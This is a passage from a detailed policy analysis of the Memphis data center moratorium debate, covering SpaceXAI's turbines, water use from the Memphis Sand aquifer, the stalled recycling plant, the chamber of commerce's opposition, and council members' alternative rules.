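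These rulings let the lawsuit continue but don't decide what penalties the company owes or whether anyone became ill. They are still a serious setback for the company, because the exemption was its main reason for running the turbines without a permit. The decision is based on Mississippi's air plan and doesn't bind anyone in Tennessee, where the NAACP has appealed the county permit for the South Memphis turbines. But Mississippi's plan adopts federal rules, so the reasoning could have some influence in Tennessee.

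### Race

All three of the company's sites in Memphis are in or near Black neighborhoods. When council members presented draft data center rules on September 1, Yolanda Cooper-Sutton said the drafts did nothing about data centers being placed in Black communities. Philip Spinosa, who represents a mostly white district, had offered one of the drafts.

Amber Sherman, a community organizer, said during public comment that Spinosa had introduced a framework "that we didn't ask for" when residents had asked for a moratorium. She wanted to know why council members, "especially the white ones," so often disregarded the community, and said the council was trying to please businesses and donors, the Memphis Flyer reported.

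This was too harsh as a description of the votes up to that point. All thirteen members, including the white members, had backed the moratorium on August 18, and it passed its second reading the day Sherman spoke. But she had reason to worry about what came next. The council's attorney had said the moratorium would no longer be needed once regulations were in place, so Spinosa's framework could have ended the pause early without limiting where companies build.

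KeShaun Pearson calls the pattern "digital redlining," after the old practice of denying loans to people in Black neighborhoods. He said Musk was following the example of the Valero oil refinery and the Tennessee Valley Authority, and that such choices reinforce the idea that some communities can be sacrificed.

Musk said he chose the Electrolux plant because reusing a factory was faster than building from scratch. That may well be his whole motive, and it has nothing to do with race, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can add to the burden on a Black neighborhood without considering who lives there. Past decisions put factories near Boxtown, and the industrial zoning and power lines those factories left behind now attract data centers.

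Some of the rules that other cities have adopted or proposed would not meet Cooper-Sutton's objection. Restricting data centers to industrial land, for example, would steer them toward places like Boxtown in Memphis. A rule that met her objection would probably have to count the pollution sources already near a site and make it harder to add another. The council could write such a rule without mentioning race, which would make it easier to defend in court.

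### Residents who opposed the pause

Some Memphians thought the pause was the wrong remedy. Kelly Lomax, an executive at the Dunavant companies, accepted that some neighbors felt unheard and called that "a gap we have to close." But in *We can have data centers while also protecting Memphis and Memphians*, Lomax (2026) argued that a blanket moratorium would halt new construction jobs and tax-base growth while leaving the existing plants in place.

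The point about existing plants is good. Anyone who supported the pause only for health reasons was hoping for better rules on the next project. The jobs argument is weaker, because the pause would have delayed new projects for only a year. Still, a company might go elsewhere rather than wait, and that would be a real loss for a construction worker in Memphis.

Richard Massey, a community organizer and University of Memphis student, took the other side the same day in *Other cities have limited data center development. Memphis can too* (Massey, 2026). He called it a "false choice" to say that Memphis must either accept data centers without safeguards or be left behind.

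### Which turbine rules the city could impose

Massey wanted the city to treat clean air as non-negotiable. Protect Our Aquifer, the local water group, asked for minimum standards on air pollution. Its director, Sarah Houston, wanted the council to regulate turbines, preferably through a joint ordinance with the county. The NAACP's lawyers had been asking that no turbine run without an air permit and the best available controls.

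The city does not issue air permits, but before approving construction it could probably require a developer to name its power source in the site plan and show that it has an air permit for any turbines. The zoning code could also set a minimum distance between turbines and homes, limit their noise, or ban them as a data center's main source of power. To close the gap that xAI used in 2024, the rule would have to cover turbines on trailers, however briefly they stay.

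The moratorium's definition of a data center already came close to this. The Memphis Flyer quoted it as including "mechanical equipment, and supporting infrastructure," which would very likely cover a row of turbines beside a new building.

Limits on the exhaust itself are mainly up to the Shelby County Health Department and the joint Air Pollution Control Board. The council could press them to be stricter and pay for monitors. It has no authority over the turbines in Southaven, which are close enough to Memphis for their exhaust to cross the state line.

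## Protect Our Aquifer's proposed rules on water, public notice and secrecy

Protect Our Aquifer offered the longest list of rules of any local group that supported the pause. Residents founded it in 2016, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) planned to drill its own wells for a new gas-fired power plant near an old coal ash site in southwest Memphis. *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) reports that TVA relented in 2019 and agreed to buy water from MLGW, whose wells are farther from the ash. Colossus 1 is next to that power plant.

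On August 18, Protect Our Aquifer said a pause "is not a verdict on this industry" and that the city should spend the 12 months writing "rules that should have existed for over two years." According to the Memphis Flyer, the group asked for minimum standards on water sources, air pollution, public notice and community benefits, and for voting seats for affected residents alongside industry experts. It also wanted SpaceXAI to give a schedule and completion date for the water-recycling plant the company had promised. At the second reading, the group's director, Sarah Houston, called for turbine rules, a ban on city officials signing nondisclosure agreements, and a joint ordinance with the county.

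### The Memphis Sand aquifer

An aquifer is an underground layer of sand or rock that holds water between its grains. MLGW pumps all of the city's drinking water from wells in the Memphis Sand aquifer. Stockard (2018), in *State Water Plan Seeks to Protect Memphis Sands Aquifer*, wrote that the aquifer supplied 159 million gallons a day to public water systems and was in no danger of drying up.

Contamination is the more serious worry. A thick layer of clay separates the aquifer from the shallow groundwater above it, but the clay has gaps, called breaches. In a 2023 study, the University of Memphis and MLGW counted six known breaches and 36 suspected ones. Pumping lowers the pressure around a well, so shallow water can flow down through a nearby breach and carry pollution with it. Daniel Larsen, an earth scientist at the university, told Wittenberg and Willson that heavier pumping near the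 breaches raises the risk.

People in southwest Memphis fear arsenic more than any other pollutant. Protect Our Aquifer says on its web page *xAI Supercomputer* that arsenic is in the shallow groundwater at TVA's coal ash ponds and directly above the Davis Wellfield, which supplies drinking water. TVA says its ash has not affected the aquifer, and it is pumping out and treating groundwater at the site. Larsen said he and other researchers lack up-to-date independent data for the area, so it is hard to say how close the danger is.

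### How data centers use water for cooling

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. An evaporative system sends warm water through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. The operator has to keep replacing the lost water, and also has to drain some of what remains because minerals build up in it.

A closed-loop system circulates the same water or coolant through sealed pipes. Fans and chillers, which work like large refrigerators, pass the heat to the outside air. The system needs very little water after the first fill, but it usually uses more electricity.

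Some data centers use a sealed loop to carry heat from the chips to an evaporative tower outside. A developer could truthfully call that closed-loop cooling and still use a great deal of water, so a cap on gallons per day would be harder to get around than a rule that only required a closed loop.

Colossus 2 seems to be cooled mainly by air. Epoch AI (2026) lists its cooling equipment as air-cooled chillers and condensers, including 121 chillers in place in September 2025.

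### How much water the SpaceXAI sites use

Early projections of Colossus 1's water use exceeded a million gallons a day. The site's highest use in 2025 was about 381,000 gallons a day, between early August and early September, according to The Daily Memphian's *What a year’s worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025). By March 2026, daily use had more than doubled. Protect Our Aquifer found that xAI bought over 25 million gallons that month, or 812,502 a day, and expected the figure to rise in summer, the Memphis Flyer reported.

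MLGW said the company had requested up to 3.7 million gallons a day for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Protect Our Aquifer's website gives a projected demand of 5.7 million gallons a day, seven times what Colossus 1 used in March.

Colossus 1's March use comes to about 0.5 percent of the 159 million gallons a day that public systems were drawing in 2018, and the full request to 2.3 percent. The shares of MLGW's own pumping would be somewhat higher, since the 159 million gallons include other suppliers. Smart City Memphis pointed out that xAI was not the largest water user in the city. MLGW's ten biggest customers, including the Valero refinery and Nucor Steel, together use more than three billion gallons a year, or over 8 million a day.

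A rough calculation suggests that Colossus 1 does not remove most of its heat by evaporation either. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so evaporating all 812,502 gallons would have removed about 85 megawatts, a quarter of the site's estimated computing load. This conclusion would not hold if much of the hardware was idle in March.

The data centers are not about to drain the aquifer, so the case for regulating them depends on where the pumping takes place and how fast it is growing. Even a small share of the region's water could matter if it came from wells close to both a breach in the clay and a source of arsenic.

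### The Colossus Water Recycling Facility

The recycling plant would have ended Colossus 1's use of drinking water. The city's T.E. Maxson wastewater plant, next to the data center, discharges treated wastewater into the Mississippi River. The recycling plant would clean some of that water further, to keep it from leaving mineral deposits in cooling equipment, and sell it for industrial use. TVA's gas plant and Nucor Steel were also possible customers.

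Protect Our Aquifer had campaigned for a plant like this before xAI came to Memphis, mainly to get TVA to stop using drinking water. MLGW was also planning one. Doug McGowen, MLGW's chief executive, said xAI offered to build it because local officials asked, and because the company could find the money sooner than the city could. According to Houston, officials told xAI that the community would fight the company if it drilled a well.

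Wastewater Digest, a trade publication, puts the capacity at up to 13 million gallons a day and the cost at $80 million. McGowen said the $80 million was xAI's optimistic figure and that MLGW had told the company from the start to expect about $200 million.

The plant's capacity is 16 times Colossus 1's water use in March, so most of the benefit to the aquifer would have to come from other customers. Moms Clean Air Force, an environmental campaign group, wrote that the plant would reduce the strain on the aquifer by "only 9%." That is a large saving for one plant, and roughly what to expect if it ran at full capacity and all of its water replaced pumping.

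xAI broke ground in October 2025 and planned to have recycled water by the fall of 2026. In March 2026 SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell praised the project at a White House meeting with President Trump. Work stopped in April. The project manager, Mark Carroll, told The Daily Memphian that the decision surprised him and that a warehouse full of custom-built equipment was waiting for installation. Musk wrote on X that the company needed to finish its second data center first.

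The city could not make xAI resume work on the plant. The mayor's office said that the plant was a private development with no public incentives, and that the city could buy back the land for lack of progress only if construction had not begun. By then the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on construction. Tannera Gibson, the city's chief legal officer, described a broader right, telling council members that the city could "claw the land back" if xAI never built the plant, but would have to negotiate over whatever already stood there, according to the Memphis Flyer. Under either reading, the city could at most recover the land, which would not supply any recycled water.

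The council had approved the sale of that land in 2025. This was one of the few times the company needed a council vote, and the council could have insisted on a deadline with penalties. Environmentalists blame city officials, with some justification, for failing to get a binding commitment.

Later in 2026, Mayor Young announced that SpaceXAI's president, Michael Nicolls, had promised to resume construction of its wastewater-treatment plant by the end of March 2027. McGowen said it would take that long because the original engineers had left and the company needed a new team. SpaceXAI repeated the promise on X, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI once again said it will restart work on water plant*. On November 20, city officials confirmed that work would resume in January, as the company had promised in a September letter, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials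 confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

Protect Our Aquifer asked in August for a completion date, which none of this provides. The original schedule allowed about a year for construction, and xAI had used roughly six months when work stopped. Even if the new team loses no time, the plant probably won't open before the middle of 2027. Houston wanted the terms put in a legally binding document and wanted the company to explain them at a public hearing. The moratorium could not have forced SpaceXAI to agree, but the council might get a deadline by making the plant a condition of a later approval the company needs.

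### A standard for water sources

Colossus 2 would not use recycled water even if the company finished the recycled water plant, because the plant would serve the area around Colossus 1. A standard for water sources would require the developer of the next data center to say, before it opens, where its cooling water will come from and how much it will need on the hottest day. The standard could then require recycled water where a supply exists and limit the use of drinking water elsewhere. Council member Jeff Warren's proposal to ban cooling that evaporates large amounts of water would be one version of this standard.

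The council and the county commission could put such a standard in the zoning code. MLGW could also write limits into its contracts with large customers, which might be quicker.

Higher water prices would be unlikely to have the same effect. Protect Our Aquifer found that xAI paid 19 cents per 100 gallons while regular customers paid 32. xAI's water for March cost about $48,000, and the regular rate would have added about $33,000. The company collects $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic, so that increase would give it little reason to change its cooling system. Still, the group has a reasonable complaint that it is unfair for the biggest users to pay the least per gallon. It has pressed the council on this because MLGW's proposed rate increase needs the council's approval.

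An industrial user might object that data centers would face limits that a refinery or a yeast factory does not. The simplest answer would be to apply the standard to every large new user of cooling water. Protect Our Aquifer would have little reason to oppose this, since it began by fighting a power plant.

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, supports closed-loop requirements but warns that they cover only the water used inside the building. A cooling system that needs more power can shift water use to the power plant. The group cites federal figures that gas plants withdraw around 2,800 gallons of water per megawatt-hour and coal plants around 19,000. Those figures probably overstate how much water is lost, because plants return much of what they withdraw. Still, TVA's gas plant in Memphis draws on the same aquifer as the data center, so the council would need to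 count the water used by both.

### Public notice

Minihard's permit application did not reveal what the building was for, so publishing applications would not be enough. A notice rule would also have to require the developer to state that the building is a data center and give its expected power and water use, and require the city to send that information to council members and nearby residents.

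Protect Our Aquifer and three other environmental groups had already written to Mayor Young and the county mayor, Lee Harris, to request a public hearing on xAI's water use. The groups wanted xAI, MLGW, the health department and the county's groundwater board to attend. According to Houston, Young replied that the city "will not be hosting a public meeting on this matter."

The council could require notice for building permits in the city without waiting for a full set of zoning rules. A developer might fairly object that disclosure helps competitors and drives up land prices while a company is still looking for a site, but that concern is much weaker once the company has applied to build. Notice alone would give residents time to organize, hire a lawyer or negotiate, but not the power to refuse a by-right project.

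### Nondisclosure agreements

MLGW officials signed nondisclosure agreements over xAI, promising to keep information secret. Protect Our Aquifer accepts that economic development projects often have code names and a period of secrecy, but it says contracts involving public assets, such as the drinking water supply, need public scrutiny.

The advocacy group Public Citizen found such agreements in 80 percent of Virginia localities with data centers, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy. The alliance wants to end them throughout the Southeast.

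Houston asked for a ban on city officials signing nondisclosure agreements. The council could probably pass one for city employees. To cover the officials who signed in 2024, the ban would also have to name MLGW, which the city owns but which has its own board. It could not bind the Greater Memphis Chamber, a private organization, so a company could still tell the chamber everything and the city very little until it was ready to file for permits.

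Businesses have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and some might avoid a city that could not promise confidentiality. But Microsoft has stopped using confidentiality agreements with local governments, so at least one very large developer thinks it can manage without them. A compromise would let officials keep technical designs secret, but never the company's name, the location, or the amount of power and water. Memphis residents did not have that information in 2024.

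### Voting seats for residents

Protect Our Aquifer wanted people directly affected by data centers to vote alongside experts from different industries. This would address the complaint that officials and businesses make the decisions and residents get two minutes to speak afterward. The voting seats would fit most naturally on a panel that drafts the rules during the moratorium. The council could create that panel by resolution.

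Residents would have votes on the panel, but only the council and the county commission can pass an ordinance, so elected officials could still ignore the panel's recommendations. The council would also have to decide who counts as directly affected. Someone living half a mile from a turbine clearly does, but everyone in Memphis drinks from the aquifer, so every resident could arguably qualify. If the mayor or the council picked the members, they could choose residents who already agreed with them. Letting neighborhood associations near the sites nominate their own members would reduce that risk.

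### One ordinance for the city and the county

If the city alone adopts rules, a developer can build just outside the city limits and draw on the same aquifer. A joint ordinance would prevent this within Shelby County. It would also use the county's powers over air permits and groundwater. Shelby County is the only place in Tennessee with a groundwater board, according to Protect Our Aquifer, but in 39 years the county has not produced a groundwater protection plan. The group wants residents to lead in writing one.

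Houston conceded that regulating data centers "holistically" across both governments is "going to take time," the Memphis Flyer reported. This is the best argument on her list for a full year's pause, because the council could address notice and nondisclosure agreements in a few months, but changes to the joint zoning code would probably take longer.

A joint ordinance would not cover Southaven, a few miles to the south, where SpaceXAI's data center also depends on municipal water from the Memphis Sand aquifer. Memphis could protect its own wells from a badly placed data center but would have no say over pumping in Southaven.

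### The call for an 18-month pause in five states

On the day of the first vote in Memphis, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy called for an 18-month moratorium on new large data centers in Tennessee, Georgia, Florida and the Carolinas. Its demands overlap with Protect Our Aquifer's on secrecy, water and air permits, but the alliance is more concerned with electricity bills and new fossil fuel plants. It wants data centers to pay for the power plants and grid connections they need, and to disclose their energy use.

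The group gives two reasons for choosing 18 months. The first is that lawmakers elsewhere have picked the same length, including in Maine, where the governor vetoed the bill. The second is that if developers insist the AI race will be over in 18 months, a pause of that length is hardly unreasonable. Neither reason shows that the rules would take 18 months to write. Protect Our Aquifer's choice of 12 months at least matched an ordinance the council was about to vote on.

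The regional pause would need action by five state legislatures or a great many cities and counties, because no single government could impose it. The group planned to petition local officials and the state commissions that regulate electric utilities. It has long experience with those commissions in Georgia and North Carolina. Petitioning a state commission is less useful in Memphis, because TVA is a federal agency that Tennessee's utility commission does not regulate.

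Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *4 Reasons SACE Calls for 18-Month Moratorium* (2026) also cites the risks that AI spending will not pay off and cause a financial crisis, and that AI companies could lose control of their systems. The group's director, Stephen A. Smith, said any one of its concerns was "reason enough to pause." A city council can do little about either risk through its zoning code, and none of Protect Our Aquifer's proposed rules depends on them.

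## Why the Greater Memphis Chamber opposed the pause, and what SpaceXAI did

The Greater Memphis Chamber opposed the moratorium mainly because it thought the city would lose bargaining power. In its August 18 statement, the chamber argued that some places turn data centers away because they are short of power, infrastructure, water or logistics, the Memphis Flyer reported. It said Memphis "has all three," although it had listed four. The chamber concluded that the city's competitive position had never been stronger and that a moratorium would give up its leverage.

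Memphis had a lot to offer data center companies, but by-right zoning left the city with very little it could withhold from them, which limited its leverage.

### The chamber's work for the company

Ted Townsend, the chamber's chief executive, pitched Memphis to Musk by video on March 10, 2024, from a hotel conference room in Austin, Texas. He had practiced the pitch at least a dozen times, according to The Daily Memphian's *Behind the Musk deal*.

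After xAI chose Memphis, the chamber assigned a five-member team to give the company what the chamber called "round-the-clock concierge service." The chamber also managed the company's public relations and hosted at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project, but no open ones, ProPublica reported in 2025. Beverly Robertson, a former chamber president, could not recall a similar effort for any other company.

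In June 2025 the chamber mailed postcards to at least two neighborhoods that listed nine agencies as having "regulatory oversight and authority" over the supercomputer. Two of the nine, MLGW and the state environment department, told reporters they had no such authority. Bobby White, the chamber's chief government affairs officer, wrote the text. He said he had used "regulatory" loosely and that xAI had not asked for the mailer.

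The chamber may still be right about the moratorium, but this record is a reason to be careful with the pledge in its August statement. The chamber said it was committed to making sure that any additional data centers invest sustainably in the community, but it has no power to make a company do so. In 2025 White said xAI was "doing as much as you could hope a company would do" for the environment, and the following April the company stopped work on its water-recycling plant.

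### Why other places refuse data centers

The chamber's explanation for opposition elsewhere is partly right. When Knoxville's mayor asked for a pause in July, the city said that large data centers can need excessive amounts of electricity and water. But it also said they can be noisy, and Nashville's rules keep them away from places such as zoos. More power lines would not solve problems with noise or location.

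Some places with plenty of infrastructure have also resisted data centers. ProPublica mentions Prince William County, Virginia, where residents have used zoning restrictions to keep them out. The county is part of Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world. The chamber says Memphis has everything a data center needs, but all thirteen council members voted for a pause.

The chamber's argument doesn't really need this premise, though. More than 100 local governments, whatever their reasons, had banned or restricted data centers by August 2026, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods to developers and investors. The firm cites an estimate that these measures blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. Fewer open sites elsewhere should make a site in Memphis more valuable.

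### Whether Memphis has the power, water and logistics

The chamber's claim about logistics is the easiest to accept. Memphis is a national distribution center and the headquarters of FedEx, and it had an empty factory with heavy power lines when xAI was looking for one. The city also has a large supply of water. Colossus 1 uses a small share of what the region pumps, but a new site in the wrong place could put the aquifer at risk.

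Electricity supply is the weak point. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Doug McGowen, MLGW's chief executive, said the utility was excited about xAI's prospects but was "dealing with the physical realities of what our utility system can provide." The company has since relied heavily on its own gas turbines. Three of its four data centers in the area run partly on the Southaven power plant, according to Hardiman. Epoch AI suggests the company may have put those turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval.

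SpaceXAI could build quickly in Memphis largely because it did not wait for the local grid. The chamber could answer that a company with its own power plant puts less strain on everyone else's supply. In his July letter to Musk, Pallone conceded that off-grid turbines might save the community money on electricity but called the harm to people's health "an unacceptable trade-off."

### Whether a pause would surrender leverage

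The sponsors thought new rules would give the city more bargaining power. Council members described the moratorium as a way to regulate expansions on the city's own terms. Philip Spinosa, who offered a plan to regulate data centers without waiting a year, also thought Memphis had bargained badly. "We have not exercised our leverage to benefit the entire community," he said, as quoted by Word in Black.

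If SpaceXAI wanted to put a fifth data center on industrial land in Memphis, the city could not, under the August 2026 rules, ask for local hiring or a completion date for the recycling plant in return for its approval. A special use permit requirement would let the council ask for both and vote no if the company refused.

White had made a similar point in 2025 while defending xAI against critics. He said he had told activists that changing a company's behavior "comes down to changing the policy that allows for it." The sponsors were trying to change the policy, and the chamber could have supported new rules while opposing the year-long wait.

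The chamber's strongest argument against the pause is that SpaceXAI can leave. Marilyn Gooch, a Boxtown resident, remembered White telling a church meeting that Memphis needed the tax revenue and had to keep companies from moving across the state line. On September 1, Southaven approved another SpaceXAI building, which shows that this was a real possibility. If a project moved a few miles south, Memphis would lose the taxes and might still get some of the exhaust.

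The company also has options farther away. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) found 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX computing capacity under construction in November, at existing and new sites.

A pause would therefore involve some risk. If the council had adopted the one-year ordinance in October 2026, the city could not have approved a new data center until about October 2027. Musk wanted to add most of his planned capacity during those months. Because of that urgency, the company might have accepted conditions in Memphis, or it might have put its next building somewhere else. The safest way for the city to keep its leverage would be to write predictable rules quickly. If a pause ended without new rules, the chamber's argument would be much stronger, because the city would have turned projects away for a year and gained nothing to bargain with.

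Five days before the first vote, Mayor Young wrote in *Data center investment requires new rules for growth* (2026) that successful communities would be able to both support major investment and keep residents' trust.

### Other business and union voices

Kelly Lomax is president of Dunavant's logistics company, and the chamber counts logistics among the city's strengths. Lomax opposed the pause, writing in The Daily Memphian that a blanket moratorium "fixes none of the problems." The pause alone would not fix them, but the sponsors wanted it so that they could write rules that would.

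Jason Brown, representing the plumbers and pipefitters' union UA Local 333, told the city council in Lansing, Michigan, that a moratorium could hurt the local economy and made the city seem "unwilling to hear any new ideas," according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Some residents also worried that developers would go to other cities. The council passed the 182-day pause by a vote of 7–1.

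Building trades unions have more at stake than a data center's permanent jobs, because their members build it and install its pipes and wiring. A pipefitter may go from one construction site to the next, so a year without new projects could mean a year of looking for work elsewhere. In Memphis the effect would have been smaller at first, because work would probably have continued at the sites already under construction.

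### What SpaceXAI and Musk did

Neither SpaceXAI nor Musk appears to have commented publicly on the proposed moratorium. Their conduct suggests that they intended to keep expanding whatever the council decided.

Musk announced the fourth site on X without first telling the council. On August 4, two weeks before the first vote, he discussed much larger plans with investors. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity by then and, according to its transcript of the call, expected to end the year with more than 2 (SpaceX, 2026). Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that Musk also gave a "tentative target" of 20 gigawatts of power and cooling by the end of 2027 and said the company would probably get close to 15 even with delays.

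Musk spoke to investors again on October 20, the day the longer pause failed. He now expected about 3 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, and said he would be surprised by less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

*Paul Young defiende pausa de 135 días para nuevas solicitudes* (Cardozo, 2026) reports these as targets for the Memphis area, but *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's account of the call, gives them as totals for the whole company. The two are easy to confuse because nearly all of the company's capacity had been around Memphis until then. Epoch AI's mid-June estimates for the area add up to about 1.29 gigawatts, roughly nine-tenths of what SpaceX reported for the end of that month.

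Memphis's share of SpaceX's capacity will probably fall. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 will total about 1.87 gigawatts in early 2027. If SpaceX reaches 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, more than a gigawatt will have to come from other sites or from buildings that Epoch AI hasn't counted.

The 13-gigawatt target is very ambitious. SpaceX added 0.3 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. To grow from 3 gigawatts to 13 in a year, it would have to add an average of 2.5 per quarter, about eight times as much. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is possible and say they have already identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. SpaceX could still build a lot in Memphis even if it misses the target. A tenth of the growth planned for 2027 would be 1 gigawatt, more than all of Colossus 2 used in June.

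The company was still sending workers to the area in October. It offered employees 20 percent extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), which cites an internal email that Business Insider obtained.

SpaceXAI talked to some local officials. Mayor Young said he had met senior company representatives but never Musk. The company was less willing to talk to residents. At a county health department hearing on the turbines in April 2025, its executive Brent Mayo read a statement and left before the public could comment.

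The company has also offered the community some benefits. In 2025 xAI promised repairs and new athletic fields at four neighborhood public schools. In July 2026 the company offered Memphis residents cheaper Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Techdirt's *MuskCorp Tries To Bribe Memphis With Cheaper Starlink* (2026) called this an attempt to buy their silence about pollution. The offer can't have been a response to the ordinance, which came later. The company chose both benefits without negotiating them with residents.

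### Investment and jobs

In 2025 the chamber was promoting a $12 billion project. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated the investment in Colossus 2 alone at $35.8 billion and projected that it would reach $58 billion in early 2027.

Most of this money probably does not stay in Memphis. The permit application for Minihard valued the building at $659 million, about 3 percent of the $22.2 billion increase that Epoch AI expects in Colossus 2's cost by early 2027. Much of the rest pays for processors and other equipment made elsewhere.

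The number of permanent jobs is small for an investment of this size. The first estimate, in June 2024, was in the low to mid hundreds (Fortune 2024, citing the Memphis Business Journal). The chamber later estimated 500 high-paying jobs, which comes to $24 million per job on a $12 billion investment. A warehouse or factory costing far less could employ as many people, though perhaps at lower pay.

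These figures leave out construction workers, whose jobs are a large part of the business case against a pause. They also don't show how many of the jobs go to Memphians. The October offer suggests that the company was filling at least some positions with temporary staff from its other offices.

### Property tax

The tax argument is stronger. The city planned to spend $3.3 million near Colossus 1 from fiscal year 2026, which West Kentucky Star reported was 25 percent of the tax revenue. That implies a total of about $13.2 million, with about $9.9 million left for the rest of the city's budget.

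In 2025 the chamber predicted tens of millions of dollars in city and county property taxes in the first year. The $13.2 million is only the city's part. If the county collected about the same amount, the total would be roughly $26 million, so the prediction looks reasonable. The chamber also predicted as much as $100 million for the following year. That would require far more taxable property than Colossus 1 had in that first year, but Colossus 2 could supply it.

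If xAI had asked for a tax break and received the usual maximum of 75 percent, Memphis would have collected only about $3.3 million, the amount it can now spend on the neighborhoods alone.

SpaceX could afford to contribute much more. Its AI business had $2.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from renting computing capacity to Google and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, it took in $13.2 million about every 11 hours. This suggests that the city could negotiate for more without making a project unprofitable, although a company's revenue does not determine what it owes in property tax.

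By the same figures, a one-year delay to a new site with the same tax bill as Colossus 1 would cost the city roughly $13.2 million, including the $3.3 million for the neighborhoods. If the developer went to Mississippi instead, Memphis would lose that money every year, although the amount would probably shrink as the equipment lost value. The chamber's argument is therefore much stronger if a pause would drive projects away than if it would only delay them.

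### The neighborhood fund

The city planned to divide the $3.3 million among nine projects within five miles of Colossus 1. The Memphis Flyer listed amounts for five purposes, totaling $2.32 million.

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Home repairs and housing stability | $1,400,000 | 42% |
| Neighborhood cleanup | $500,000 | 15% |
| Blight | $300,000 | 9% |
| Environmental monitoring, including air quality | $100,000 | 3% |
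| Window air conditioners, fans, filters and air purifiers | $20,000 | 0.6% |
| Other projects | about $980,000 | 30% |

For residents, home repairs could be the most valuable part. The median household income in Gooch's zip code is just under $37,000, and many families there could not easily pay for a new roof. But at $20,000 a house, $1.4 million would cover only 70 homes.

Only $120,000, less than 4 percent of the fund, would go directly to measuring air pollution or helping people cope with it at home. The $20,000 for air conditioners, fans, filters and purifiers would buy 100 items at $200 each. The rest of the listed spending is for problems that many poor neighborhoods have without a data center nearby. The fund is therefore closer to general neighborhood aid than to compensation for turbine exhaust, though that doesn't make it a bad use of the money.

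The petition *Pass Memphis's Data Center Moratorium Now* objected that the repairs would come only after the company had built. A fund that depends on property tax almost always works this way, because the city has to tax the site before it can spend the revenue. Colossus 1 came online in September 2024, and almost two years later the council was still deciding how to spend this money.

The city could fix the timing by requiring a developer to pay for air monitors and home filters before its data center opens. A special use permit could include that condition, and the chamber could support it while still opposing a moratorium.

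## Two council members' plans to regulate without waiting a year

On September 1, 2026, council members Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren each proposed data center rules that the city could adopt without waiting a year. Spinosa's plan covered electricity costs, pollution, water and jobs, while Warren's dealt mainly with cooling water. The council passed the one-year moratorium ordinance on its second reading the same day. Hardiman described the plans as part of a search for middle ground and reported that other members tried to delay them with procedural maneuvers.

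Council members were discussing rules before anyone proposed a moratorium. The Tri-State Defender reported that they discussed data center zoning in committee on July 7, three weeks before Musk announced Minihard. Brett Ragsdale, who directs the joint city-county planning division, pointed out that smaller data centers around the city support institutions such as St. Jude children's hospital. Antonio Adams, the city's chief operating officer, said he didn't want the city to signal that "data centers are bad." Warren took part in that discussion, so his September plan was probably more than an attempt to prevent the moratorium.

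### Spinosa's framework

Spinosa presented his framework to the council's Planning and Zoning committee. The Memphis Flyer described it as having five parts but listed six subjects: compliance with environmental standards, protection of ratepayers from infrastructure costs, water security, protection of residents, local economic participation, and permanent jobs. He wanted the city, the county, MLGW, TVA and residents to work out the details together. He needed all of them because the council can't issue air permits or set TVA's rates.

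He compared the growth of data centers to the space race and said Memphis could welcome them without accepting a company's terms. He called the plan "a first step" meant to establish principles and set clear expectations. The Flyer's account gives no distances, noise limits or fees, and the city couldn't enforce the principles against a developer until they were turned into rules.

The jobs requirement still needed a lot of drafting. In July the Tri-State Defender counted 3,000 SpaceXAI employees reporting to the southwest Memphis facilities, six times the 500 jobs the chamber had predicted, but the 3,000 may include temporary staff. A requirement would have to define a permanent job, specify whether contractors count, and give the city a way to check.

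### Warren's limits on cooling water

Warren proposed to ban data centers whose cooling evaporates or withdraws large amounts of local water. He also wanted public disclosure, penalties and enforcement for future expansions. He aimed to keep out projects "where we can't say how they're using our resources," but he didn't want Memphis to become "a data center desert."

The ban's effect would depend on how it defined "large." Colossus 1 used about 812,000 gallons a day in March 2026, so a daily limit of a million gallons would have allowed it, but a limit of 100,000 would not. Colossus 2 relies mostly on air cooling and might meet either limit.

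Warren's plan covered expansions, while the moratorium's definition of a data center left unclear whether they were included. The penalties would have to be large, though. AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions*, a guide for communities, criticizes Benton County, Arkansas, for setting a fine of $1,000. SpaceXAI earns that much from Anthropic about every two seconds. The institute also recommends letting cities revoke a data center's permit or its certificate of occupancy, the document that allows people to use a finished building.

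A ban on evaporative cooling would push developers toward systems that usually need more electricity. In July, Warren said he wanted SpaceXAI to supply its own power from clean sources. If a data center buys its power from the grid instead, Spinosa's promise to protect ratepayers becomes more important.

### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

An electric utility has to recover the cost of fuel, which depends on how much power people use, and the cost of power plants, substations and lines, which stays about the same regardless. It usually recovers the cost of this infrastructure over decades, through the rates that all its customers pay.

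A very large customer often needs its own substation, which lowers the voltage of the power arriving on long-distance lines. If the utility pays for the substation, all of its customers cover the cost through their rates. The same can happen with new lines, although it is harder to say who should pay for a line that other customers also use.

Power plants cost much more. The utility needs enough of them to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, usually on a hot afternoon, and a data center that runs day and night adds its full load to that hour. New plants often cost more than old ones that the utility has already paid off. If the data center pays a rate based on the average cost of old and new plants, it may pay less than the utility spends to serve it.

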